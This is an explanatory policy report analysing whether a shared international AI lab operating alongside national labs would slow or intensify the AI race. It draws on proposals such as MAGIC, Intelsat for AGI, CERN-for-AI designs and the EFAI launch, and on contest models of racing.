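# Would a joint international AI lab alongside national labs slow or intensify the AI race?

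## Shared labs, national labs and what counts as racing

A shared AI lab is one that several governments found, fund and oversee together to build advanced AI. Since 2023, researchers and policy groups have proposed several, partly to make the technology safer and partly to give countries other than the United States and China a say in it. The proposals differ on what should happen to AI development elsewhere once the shared lab opens. This matters because existing developers already compete hard enough that politicians and company leaders routinely call it a race.

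The competitors in that race are national labs, meaning AI developers under one state's authority. A national lab can be privately owned. OpenAI, for example, is a private company bound by US law. Google DeepMind also counts, though it fits the definition less neatly because its head office is in London and its parent company is American. National labs compete over the frontier, which is the level of the most capable AI systems at a given time. The frontier moves, so a lab that stops improving its systems falls behind within months. A lab can also lose its lead through theft, because anyone with a copy of a trained model's weights, the very large set of numbers that make up the model, can run it without paying to train it.

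### Coexistence and monopoly designs

In a coexistence design, the shared lab operates while national labs continue frontier development. In a monopoly design, only the shared lab may develop the most advanced AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coexistence lab run by "bridge powers", which are countries with substantial AI talent and computing power but too little to stay at the frontier alone.

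*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the purest monopoly design, in which one highly secure facility has the sole right to train AI models above a set amount of computing power. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that could do most or all of the work that people do. Signatory states would outlaw all larger training runs elsewhere. They would enforce the ban through cloud-computing companies, which already track the size of the jobs they run, and verify one another's compliance. States that refused to sign, or signed and cheated, would face export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them. The threshold would fall over time, since better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computing. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images, could still be developed as before.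 Inside the facility, researchers would begin with models at about the level of GPT-4, the leading system of 2023, and move on to more capable ones only after proving the current ones safe. The paper does not address whether states would agree to this.

A more recent plan has fewer members and much more detail. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author describes as closer to work in progress than a finished publication, proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", modelled on the intergovernmental satellite organisation. The founders would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries essential to making advanced chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The US would hold 52% of the votes, so it could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release model weights, would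 need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to develop the AI, so some of today's national labs would continue as contractors.

Members of Intelsat for AGI would agree to ban frontier training outside the project, but the draft treaty would let a member train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps) if the project approved the run and could verify that the model was not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. Countries outside the project would get cheap access to its models and a share of its equity if they also stopped frontier training, and would lose all AI-related trade if they did not.

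A formal ban may still leave a race. China could join Intelsat for AGI but would not be a founder, and Forethought concedes that such a project is less likely to include China than one led by the United Nations, "which could lead to racing or conflict". If the monopoly covers only its members, a race among many labs becomes one between the members and whoever stays out. Still, the ban is central to the case for both plans. Forethought lists reduced racing as an advantage of the project over regulated private companies because the project would be more likely to hold a monopoly. Supporters of a coexistence design can't use that argument, so they need another reason to think that labs still free to race would race less.

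### What racing consists of

Racing means spending more, moving faster or taking more risk than one otherwise would, because a rival might get there first. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, according to the Washington think tank Brookings. They would spend some of that even without rivals, since customers pay for computing and AI services. Only the rest counts as racing, and the companies' accounts don't show how much that is.

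The motive is clearer in public statements. "The U.S. cannot lose to China in the AI arms race," Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said in a clip that Brookings played on a podcast about US–China relations. Anthropic, itself a leading developer, argued in *2028* (2026) that the US and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments and have only a limited time to set the terms of the competition. Brookings describes Chinese policymakers as running several races, with more attention to efficient models and wide adoption than to reaching AGI first. If that is right, Americans are partly reading a race into Chinese behaviour, though a mistaken belief about a rival can drive spending just as a correct one can.

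How hard a competitor races should depend on its prize gap, the difference between what it gets by winning and what it gets by losing. Suppose a government values winning at 100 and losing at 20, a prize gap of 80. If a guaranteed share of the winner's benefits raises the value of losing to 60, the gap shrinks to 40 and the government has less reason to cut corners. Making winning more valuable would widen the gap and give it more reason to do so.

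Racing also has three components, and they can move separately:

- total spending and speed, meaning how much all labs together put into frontier development and how fast capability grows;
- risk taken with safety, for instance by shortening tests or releasing a system that its developers do not yet understand;
- secrecy or hostility between states, such as espionage, export bans or a refusal to share safety findings.

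Forethought's Intelsat for AGI shows how a shared lab could speed up AI development while lowering its risk. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. The author accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, and would "gladly trade" the lost time for a lead long enough to let the developers slow down or stop at dangerous moments. Risk would fall if the project actually gained that lead. If national labs operated alongside it, the same large run would reduce risk less, because rivals would keep training during the pause.

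The current American debate links the components differently. It centres on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of 2 December 2026, sets out the position of Anthropic and many of the officials and analysts who favour tight controls on technology exports to China. They think fully automated AI research would be dangerous enough to justify speed limits at the frontier, but that the US can safely slow down only if China slows at the same time, so they want tighter controls on chips. This plan would reduce speed but increase hostility. Whether that counts as less racing overall depends on whether one fears accidents more than war between the US and China.

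### Slower or faster than what?

Whether a shared lab slows or intensifies the race depends on what it is compared with. For a coexistence design, the main comparison is with the same national labs over the same period, without a shared lab. Comparing the race before and after the shared lab opens would be a poor test, because cheaper chips or a research breakthrough could speed everything up in the same years. Both scenarios start with the same national labs, but a shared lab may well change how those labs behave, and the dispute is about that change.

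Forethought also compares its project with a US-only government project, regulated private companies and a UN-led project, and lists different pros and cons each time. Compared with a US-only project, for example, pooled resources might give a longer lead and so reduce the pressure to build dangerous military applications, but bureaucracy might let competitors overtake. These comparisons are legitimate, but they don't show what happens when a shared lab is added and all the national labs continue.

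For spending, the main comparison comes down to simple arithmetic:

change in total spending = shared lab's budget − displacement + reaction of other labs

Displacement happens when countries close or shrink national work because the shared lab does it instead. Suppose the members put $10 billion a year into a shared lab and cut $4 billion from their own programmes. If nobody else responds, total spending rises by $6 billion. If labs in non-member countries feel threatened and add $3 billion, the total increase is $9 billion. If they feel less threatened and cut $7 billion, total spending ends up $1 billion lower than before. A monopoly design legally requires displacement at the frontier. In a coexistence design displacement is voluntary, and each member has some reason to let the others make the cuts.

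Looking only at money misses spillover, which is knowledge produced in one lab that makes progress easier in another. Even safety work can cause it. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of researchers who want less opaque AI and might find ways to get the same capability from a smaller opaque model. Anyone who applied those methods to the largest models would get much more capable ones. For this reason, they want MAGIC to vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from signatory countries, and to bind departing staff with non-compete clauses. A coexistence lab could adopt both rules but would have a harder time enforcing them, because its researchers could return to frontier labs at home.

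### The competitors in December 2026

The most useful single measure of who can train frontier models is computing power (compute), because chips are physical and can be counted. Most public estimates come from the research group Epoch AI, which found that in May 2025 the US had about three quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China had 15%. Abecassis and colleagues used the same figures in November 2025 and put the European Union at 5%.

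China's share is smaller when compute is counted by owner. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, with Google owning about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5%. That figure omits smuggled chips and the computing that Chinese firms rent abroad, so it understates what they can use, possibly by a lot. A separate estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit of compute, by the end of 2025. That would be roughly a third of all China's compute. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, which suggests that the other figures here are uncertain too.

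In the newest count, from October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records and found that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 had ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share is growing. It was 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same research, 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. According to the same report, China has 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but its share of computing power is lower because its chips are weaker on average.

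By subtraction, about 18% went to all other countries together. That is more than China's share, but chips located in these countries may belong to American cloud companies. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that in October 2025 the G7 countries other than the US had 79,000 H100-equivalents in large clusters, compared with 231,000 for China and 1,079,000 for the US. A shared lab of bridge powers could therefore displace little frontier work by its own members, and the labs whose reactions matter most would be outside it.

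Policy could change these proportions substantially. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American chips in overseas data centres. Rhodium Group estimates that by 2030 compute installed in the US could be 3 to 17 times what Chinese firms have available, depending on how strictly Washington enforces its controls and how well China's own chip production goes.

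Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American frontier developers with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. The independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top of its ranking in early September, followed by Meta, SpaceXAI, the Chinese firms Moonshot and Z.AI, and Google. All seven are American or Chinese. OpenAI and Google have since released new models. In November, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second overall and found Google's Gemini 4 Neon slightly more capable than the earlier Gemini 4 Carbon.

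Estimates of the AI gap between the US and China differ. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind, while *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, puts the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Both could be true, since a lead of a few percent on a test can take months to close.

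### The claims in dispute

Supporters of a shared lab alongside national labs make three claims. First, governments that pool researchers and money can do work that none could afford alone, with less duplication. Second, a shared lab can develop safety norms that national labs then adopt. Third, members guaranteed access to the results have less to lose if a rival gets ahead, which narrows their prize gap and lowers the pressure to race.

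Critics give three reasons to think a shared lab would intensify the race. A shared lab that gets near the frontier is one more competitor, and the others may speed up to stay ahead of it. Its members will take what they learn back to their national labs, which will then advance faster. And governments can point to their part in the shared lab as evidence of restraint while they expand their programmes at home.

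## What the proposals would build

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets its member countries share machines that few of them could afford alone. Many people have called for a "CERN for AI", but they mean quite different institutions by it. The plans that leave at least some national labs at work fall into four types:

- a merger, in which leading rival labs move some or all of their frontier work into one project;
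- a catch-up lab, which countries behind the frontier build in order to reach it;
- a safety centre, which studies and tests other developers' models;
- a shared computing facility, which supplies chips to many users and may train no models of its own.

The types overlap, since a catch-up lab needs computing power and will probably do some safety research. But a merger removes competitors, a catch-up lab adds one, and the other two don't have to compete with national labs.

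### A merger of leading labs

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, sketches a merger in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. A small but growing coalition of companies and countries would pool its resources in one civilian project, possibly spread over several sites. Over time the project would become the leading developer of advanced AI.

The coalition's members would first design secure chips and data centres that protect model weights to level 5, the highest on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Next they would work together on safety and agree on a plan for building AI well beyond human intelligence. They would scale up only after that, and finally distribute smaller versions of the resulting models around the world. Brundage puts security first because otherwise thieves, including reckless ones, would probably steal whatever the members discovered together. He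 expects the stages to overlap.

The companies would remain rivals in the early stages. They might form a joint venture to build secure data centres, sharing power and guards but keeping separate chips. Some of the early work could also ease the dispute over chip exports. The US can now either sell its best chips to a country it distrusts and rely on a signed promise about their use, or refuse to sell. Location trackers and tamper-proof identifiers would give it an option between these two.

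Brundage leaves open how much the project would absorb existing labs rather than complement them, and his argument about racing depends heavily on the answer. Like Forethought, he wants one project to have a large enough lead to slow down for safety. He adds that smaller developers would then have less reason to neglect safety, because they could not catch up even by ignoring it completely.

This argument requires a large lead but no legal ban, so it could apply to a joint lab that operates alongside national labs. Suppose three labs have 40, 35 and 25 units of computing power, which puts the leader 5 units ahead. If the top two merge, the new project is 50 units ahead of the remaining lab and has time to wait. If governments instead build a fourth lab with 10 units, the leader is still only 5 units ahead, so no lab gains time to wait.

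A small lab with better algorithms could partly make up for having less computing power. Brundage therefore wants the project to test internal barriers, so that a researcher who left or leaked would know only some of its methods. He thinks this may be impractical if the barriers stop outsiders from trusting the project.

The bigger difficulty is getting the leaders to join, because a lab that expects to win has the least to gain from merging. Brundage assumes for most of his sketch that the main companies and governments want to take part, and he concedes that nobody has yet written a detailed plan that fits their incentives. Who joins also affects hostility between states. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) want the United States and China to back the same lab. China could easily see a merger of American labs alone as a bid for dominance. Brundage has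 a similar worry, and asks for a public effort on security because other countries might see a secret one as an attempt to race ahead.

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, has considered a joint lab with legal backing. Under its proposed *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, countries could sort AI into four tiers:

- low-risk AI, which would need no internationally coordinated regulation;
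- higher-risk AI, which developers could build under licence and to common safety standards;
- very high-risk AI, which developers could build and run only inside an international joint lab;
- AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity, which nobody could develop until sufficient safety measures existed.

*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), written for CIGI, describes a design in which the joint lab would have a monopoly on very high-risk AI but coexist with other labs working on anything less risky.

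Biologists already work in a similar way, studying harmless microbes almost anywhere but handling the Ebola virus only in high-containment laboratories. AI is harder to sort by risk, because doctors usually learn how dangerous a virus is from patients, while a developer has to guess how dangerous a model will be before training it. If governments drew the line for very high-risk AI above today's frontier, national labs could go on racing until they reached it, but if they drew it below the frontier, those labs would have to stop their most advanced work or move it into the joint lab.

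### A catch-up lab

Most bridge powers have no leading lab to merge. In a blueprint hosted by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis and colleagues argue that these countries must choose between dependency and weakness. If they adopt American or Chinese AI, the suppliers can copy their data, raise prices or cut them off. If they limit their use of it, they fall behind economically and militarily. The blueprint compares four strategies for avoiding both outcomes. Closed models are those that customers use on the developer's terms without receiving the weights, open models have published weights, and national champions are domestic AI companies.

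| Strategy | Competitive with the frontier? | Protects sovereignty? | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Yes, but several months behind, and the supplier can restrict access | No, the supplier can refuse service or change the licence | Cheap at first, but dependence continues |
| Adopt open models | No, more than six months behind closed models | Partly, some foreign dependence remains | Low direct cost |
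| Support national champions | Behind, with fragmented efforts | Partly, and may need substantial foreign ownership | Expensive, because each country duplicates infrastructure |
| Form a multinational partnership | Achievable with pooled resources and well-chosen research | Yes, through joint governance and guaranteed access | Shared costs and economies of scale |

The comparison somewhat favors the partnership because it sets three strategies that countries already use, and whose faults are known, against one that nobody has tried. It also assumes that the members will agree on sites, budgets and research priorities.

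The case against open models is also less clear than the table suggests, because Abecassis and colleagues elsewhere put the lag at only three months for some models and capabilities. A country might reasonably accept a three-month delay to save billions. Abecassis and colleagues reply that some licences forbid military use, that security agencies may stop companies from publishing the weights of more dangerous models, and that following the frontier will get harder once frontier systems speed up AI research.

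The partnership would be expensive even with shared costs. Abecassis and colleagues project the following costs for the most expensive training run and computing cluster in the world:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

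The projection of training costs starts from an estimated $480 million for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and multiplies it by 2.4 each year, the average growth between 2016 and 2024. The projection of cluster costs starts from the $3 billion of hardware behind Grok 3 and multiplies it by 1.9 each year.

These are prices for one training run and one cluster, and a leading lab may pay for several of each in a year. The training figures also leave out salaries. Other forecasts are much higher. Anthropic's chief executive expected runs costing $5–10 billion by 2026, and the forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner expected clusters costing hundreds of billions by 2028. Abecassis and colleagues warn that their method has significant limitations, so the growth in their figures is probably more informative than any single number.

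The growth makes it hard for a catch-up lab to avoid racing. A lab that spent $2.8 billion on one training run in 2027 would match the projected leader, but the same amount in 2028 would pay for only about 42% of a leading run. To stay level, the lab would have to more than double its training budget every year because its rivals were doing so, which is close to the definition of racing.

Abecassis and colleagues hope to avoid some of this expense. They don't think bridge powers need to match American or Chinese investment in the short term, and they point to DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which both got fairly close to the frontier for less money. The partnership would have a few core sites, many small exploratory projects and a few large training runs. It would concentrate on reliability and on new algorithms that might matter more than scale. Members could contribute money, computing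 power, data or staff, and receive licensing rights in proportion.

If the new algorithms worked, other labs would want them. The founders would decide whether to license the partnership's models, run them centrally or release them openly. An open release could give the methods to American and Chinese labs that have far more chips to run them on. Keeping the methods secret would preserve the partnership's advantage but add another secretive lab to the race.

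Abecassis and colleagues make one direct claim about how the partnership could improve behaviour at other labs. They think a responsible lab could attract researchers who dislike the secrecy of large companies, and that the companies would then improve their own practices in a "race-to-the-top" for scarce talent. This could reduce the risks labs take even if the partnership never reached the frontier, but it gives no one a reason to spend less.

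Most of the benefits listed for the partnership concern sovereignty, growth and influence, including stronger militaries for its members and the power to stop the US or China from setting the rules alone. The US might well object, and it would have leverage because the partnership would depend on American chips.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, has designed a European catch-up lab in more detail. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* came out a week after OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a programme of American data centres, and argues against the defeatism that spending on that scale can cause in Europe. The lab's initial members would be EU and other European Economic Area countries, along with trusted research partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada.

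The lab's mission would be to build general-purpose AI that people can trust. Its programme directors would have wide freedom to fund outside scientists, as they do at ARPA, the American defence research agency. Permanent in-house teams would handle work that needs close collaboration or tight security. Member countries would keep ultimate control through a board of representatives. Two boards of independent experts would advise them, one on whether the lab was keeping to its mission and the other on scaling and deployment.

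CFG puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, or roughly €10–12 billion a year (about $11–13 billion at the July 2026 exchange rate). If the projections by Abecassis and colleagues are right, a year's budget would buy one leading cluster in 2027, with little left for anything else, and just over half of one in 2028.

CFG wants a lab that would help European competitiveness and security from the start and could "one day" responsibly extend the capabilities of the world's most advanced systems. It doesn't expect the lab to compete at the frontier immediately, so in the early years the lab would affect the race mainly through spillover, which CFG wants to encourage. Private companies would take part from the first day, and new companies would form around the lab. This is good industrial policy if it works, but it would strengthen the members' national labs and probably displace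 little of their work.

### A safety centre

A safety centre would study and test the most advanced models instead of building competing ones. In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, Frazier (2024) argues that an international research body has the best chance of detecting AI's risks and identifying its benefits. He thinks the technology is young enough that research should take priority over regulation.

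Chatham House, the London international affairs institute, sees a similar role for a CERN for AI. Such a body could negotiate access to leading systems so that researchers could compare their safety, biases and robustness in ways no single lab could. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already made voluntary commitments to open their models to selected researchers, but Chatham House doubts that those commitments mean much without binding regulatory requirements. This is a problem for Frazier's position, because a research body intended to replace regulation may need regulation to gain access to the models.

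Wide membership would make the centre more credible but its work harder. If both American and Chinese scientists worked there, each government would have to let the other's citizens examine models it regards as strategic assets. If only one side joined, the centre could not compare all the leading systems, and the absent side would have little reason to trust the results.

One clear advantage of a safety centre over a catch-up lab is that no national lab needs to speed up to stay ahead of it. It could also cost much less, since testing a model usually takes far less computing power than training one. It could affect racing only by changing the risks that labs take, which would depend on whether they delayed or changed their systems after bad results. Some safety research might still speed up capability, the spillover that Hausenloy and colleagues worried about with MAGIC.

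### A shared computing facility

The fourth type is the closest to the real CERN, where countries jointly build and manage expensive scientific instruments. The AI equivalent is a large cluster of chips, and the EU is already subsidising several. According to *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026), the European Commission is offering €10 billion in public money and hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors. Companies would build seven "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 advanced chips each, which would more than double the computing power of the EU's existing network of 19 AI data centres.

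The existing centres are much smaller. CFG notes that a single site in the older AI Factories programme could spend at most €400 million on computing, enough for about 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, while OpenAI and others were building clusters of more than 100,000. The gigafactories would narrow that gap, but they are late. In November 2025 Abecassis and colleagues counted on five by 2027, but the Commission was still inviting bids in July 2026.

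Countries can also pool computing power without building anything together. In federated learning, each centre trains a model on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model, so countries keep control of their data and machines. Abecassis and colleagues cite a collaboration on this between GENCI, France's national supercomputing agency, and the University of Bristol, but they think concentrated clusters will still perform somewhat better.

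A computing facility has no frontier model of its own to protect, so it doesn't compete directly with AI labs, though its users may. A gigafactory that divides 100,000 chips among hundreds of universities and start-ups will probably produce much useful research but no frontier lab. If it instead gives most of them to Mistral for a year, it may help a national lab catch up. The rules for allocating chips therefore matter as much as the number of chips, and a facility could switch from supporting broad research to helping a national lab compete without changing its members or machines.

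### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026 seven countries and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which combines several of these ideas. It will pool public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory. The French presidency's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026) names the seven countries as Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. This is a much narrower group than the bridge powers that Abecassis and colleagues have in mind, and its founders do not include Britain, Canada, Japan or South Korea.

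The private partners have announced an initial €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026), which describes the lab as non-profit. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and a start in the second quarter of 2027. The difference may be the value of the public computing time. *IA*, in the Luxembourg magazine Paperjam, also reports a 2027 start but adds that the governments still have to settle exactly what each will contribute.

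The computing figure comes from a weaker source. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article by the French business site FrenchWeb, gives 100 million GPU-hours a year. A GPU is the kind of chip that does most AI training, and a GPU-hour is one such chip working for one hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400 chips running nonstop

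That is less than half the 24,000 GPUs in Jupiter, the German supercomputer, and about a ninth of the number planned for one gigafactory. If the chips are similar to Nvidia's H100, it is about 1% of what the US had in large clusters in October 2025.

If EFAI spent a whole year's computing time on a single model, it would reach only about a seventh of the 10^27-operation threshold in Forethought's draft treaty. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and large training runs typically achieve perhaps 40% of that, so a year's 100 million GPU-hours would provide about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. Newer chips might double or triple that total, but a research lab would also need much of its computing time for experiments.

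The funding supports the same conclusion. €1 billion over five years is €200 million a year, about a fiftieth of the annual budget CFG wanted. The full €1 billion would pay for roughly one leading training run at the price projected for 2026, and less than half of one at the price projected for 2027.

EFAI's purpose is therefore hard to reconcile with its resources. Telecompaper reports that the lab will work on frontier models to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers, which is the aim of a catch-up lab. Le Fil IA describes open research on new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world, which is a more realistic use of 11,400 chips. At this size, EFAI gives OpenAI or DeepSeek little reason to speed up. It could still matter to them if its researchers found a much better design, but if EFAI published that design, as open research normally requires, larger labs could use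 it too.

EFAI may not add much to total spending either. Its computing time will come from the members' public supercomputers, so other research will probably lose some hours. The main addition is about €160 million a year of private money, some of which might otherwise have gone to European AI companies.

The summit that launched EFAI also produced a separate initiative by eight European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and BMW. They promised to speed up AI development in Europe with projects that could generate up to €150 billion a year, according to Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026). That €150 billion is not part of EFAI's budget.

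President Emmanuel Macron closed the summit by telling European leaders that they had no choice but to accelerate, and that "we can win this race". Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reports these words alongside the companies' initiative, which Macron had announced with the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten. Macron's words are therefore poor evidence that the founders of EFAI see it as a competitor in the race. But France and the Netherlands launched a shared lab and promoted their own companies' AI projects at the same summit, so neither government seems to regard one as a replacement for the other.

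## What models of races predict when a shared lab is added

The simplest objection to a shared lab is that it adds a competitor to the race. EFAI is too new to show whether this is right, and nobody has yet run a large shared AI lab alongside national ones, so the evidence comes mainly from theory. Economists have modelled contests for a single prize since the 1960s, and in the past 13 years several groups have adapted these models to AI. Hardly any of the AI models include a shared lab, so applying them requires deciding which quantities a shared lab would change, such as the number of competitors or the size of the prize gap.

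### A contest for one prize

In the standard model, a lab's chance of winning is its share of total effort, so a lab that makes 30 of every 100 units of effort wins 30% of the time. Each lab weighs its chance of the prize against the cost of its effort. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, works out the equilibrium, the point at which no lab can gain by changing its own effort alone. If n equal labs pay 1 for each unit of effort and the prize gap is V, then:

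effort per lab = V(n − 1)/n²

total effort = V(n − 1)/n

With a prize gap of 100, this gives:

| Labs | Effort per lab | Total effort | Expected net gain per lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 |

The critics are right here that total effort rises. A third lab increases it by a third, but the newcomer supplies all of the increase. The first two labs each put in slightly less effort than before, because a smaller chance of winning justifies less effort.

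Narrowing the gap between what the winner and the losers receive can cancel the increase in effort from adding a third lab. If each losing lab receives benefits worth 25 and the winner still gets 100, the gap falls to 75. Three labs then make 50 units of effort in total, the same as two labs did when losers got nothing. Governments could, for example, try to narrow the gap by guaranteeing the losing labs access to the winner's AI.

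A shared lab that is less efficient than its rivals may not compete at all. Suppose two national labs pay 1 per unit of effort and the shared lab would pay 2. With 50 units already in the contest, the shared lab's first unit would cost 2 and add slightly less than a 2% chance of winning a prize worth 100, so a lab that cared only about its expected gain would stay out. Governments may fund it anyway, for sovereignty or prestige. If they pay 20 for 10 units, the two national labs each cut their effort from 25 to 24.3, but total spending rises from 50 to 68.5, which is more than three equally efficient labs would spend. The shared lab would then have a 17% chance of winning.

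Labs react differently when one already leads. If each unit of effort costs the leader 1 and the laggard 2, they make 22.2 and 11.1 units of effort. When governments add a shared lab that makes 10 units, the leader raises its effort to 24.3 and the laggard cuts its effort to 7.1. In this model, a lab with more than half of the total effort gains by responding to a new competitor with more effort, while a lab with less than half cuts back because the extra effort is no longer worth its cost. The critics' fear that other labs will speed up is therefore most plausible for a dominant lab and least plausible for one that is struggling to keep up.

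These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. Labs in the model choose their effort once, whereas real labs watch each other and adjust. The model also assumes that labs earn nothing until one of them wins, although OpenAI and Google already sell AI services. It leaves out labs learning from each other and accidents caused by haste. People also tend to compete harder than the formula predicts. Sheremeta (2013), reviewing laboratory experiments on contests, found that participants in almost all of them spent more than the equilibrium amount, and that spending varied widely among participants.

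A shared lab is unusual as a contender because several governments have to pay for it, and each would like the others to pay. Corchón's survey covers contests between groups whose members contribute voluntarily. If all members can enjoy the prize in full, and each extra unit of effort is more burdensome to a member than the last, a larger group makes more effort in total than a smaller one, even though each member contributes less. If members have to divide the prize, the smaller group can make more effort. Access to a model is closer to a prize that all members can enjoy in full, since a lab can serve one member without refusing another. Jobs, contracts and data centres have to go to one country or another, so a shared lab promoted for its industrial benefits may find it harder to raise money as more countries join.

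### Adding a lab or merging two

The same formula gives opposite results for different versions of a "CERN for AI". If two of four equal labs merge, total effort falls from 75 to 66.7, but if governments add a fifth lab, it rises to 80. Starting from five labs, a shared lab that replaces two national labs leaves four competitors and lowers the total from 80 to 75. If both members keep their labs, there are six competitors and the total rises to 83.3. The result depends on how many frontier labs close, and the bridge powers have few, so their catch-up lab would be almost entirely an addition.

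Mergers lower total effort, but the labs may not want them. With four labs in the table, two of them expect to gain 6.25 each, or 12.5 together. If they merge, the new lab is one of three and expects only 11.1, so the partners lose. The two labs that stay out each go from 6.25 to 11.1. When there are only three labs, two of them gain by merging, going from 22.2 together to 25. Huck, Konrad and Müller (2000), in *Merger in Contests*, likewise find that a merger can benefit the partners, depending on the number of contestants, how strongly effort decides the winner and what the contest looks like after the merger.

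This makes it even harder to get the leading labs to join, a difficulty Brundage raises. When many labs compete, even equally matched ones would rather let others merge, unless pooling chips and researchers makes the merged lab much more efficient than the labs were separately. But that efficiency would also change the contest, because the merged lab could put in more effort with the same resources.

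### Races in which precautions cost time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the risk of an accident when several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

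A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is enmity, which runs from 0, when teams don't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is therefore the same as the prize gap. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with haste. When µ is high, a team gains little by skipping precautions.

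The results depend on what teams know about each other. With µ and e both equal to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 67% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 75% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 75% |

For teams that know nothing, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), where e is enmity and n is the number of teams, or zero once µ is at least en. For a given µ, the risk depends only on the product of enmity and the number of teams, so adding a third team leaves it unchanged if enmity falls by a third. A joint project could both add a team and reduce enmity, and Armstrong and colleagues list joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity. They also think merging groups is the most helpful way to change the number of teams.

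In this model, an extra team can lower the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams take the big risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. At an enmity of 0.5, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 56% to 63% if µ is 1 but lowers it from 4.7% to 3.1% if µ is 4. This result would favour adding a shared lab if capability mattered much more than haste, though the risk would then be low anyway.

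When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity. A leader that is 0.3 ahead at maximum enmity chooses a safety level of 0.3, leaving a 70% chance of disaster. A shared lab built to catch up would not change that lead while it was in fourth place. If it rose to a close second, it would shrink the lead, and the leader would choose a lower safety level, making disaster more likely. A merger that extended the lead would raise the leader's safety level.

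### What rivals know and how far behind they are

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know nothing, but real labs know a good deal about their own models. The practical choice is whether they also learn about other labs' models. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) shows that this knowledge can raise or lower risk. States that discover a wide gap between them compete less, because the one behind may give up, but states that discover they are close cut safety drastically to win. On balance, public information is less risky than private information, except in highly decisive races, where a small lead makes victory much more likely.

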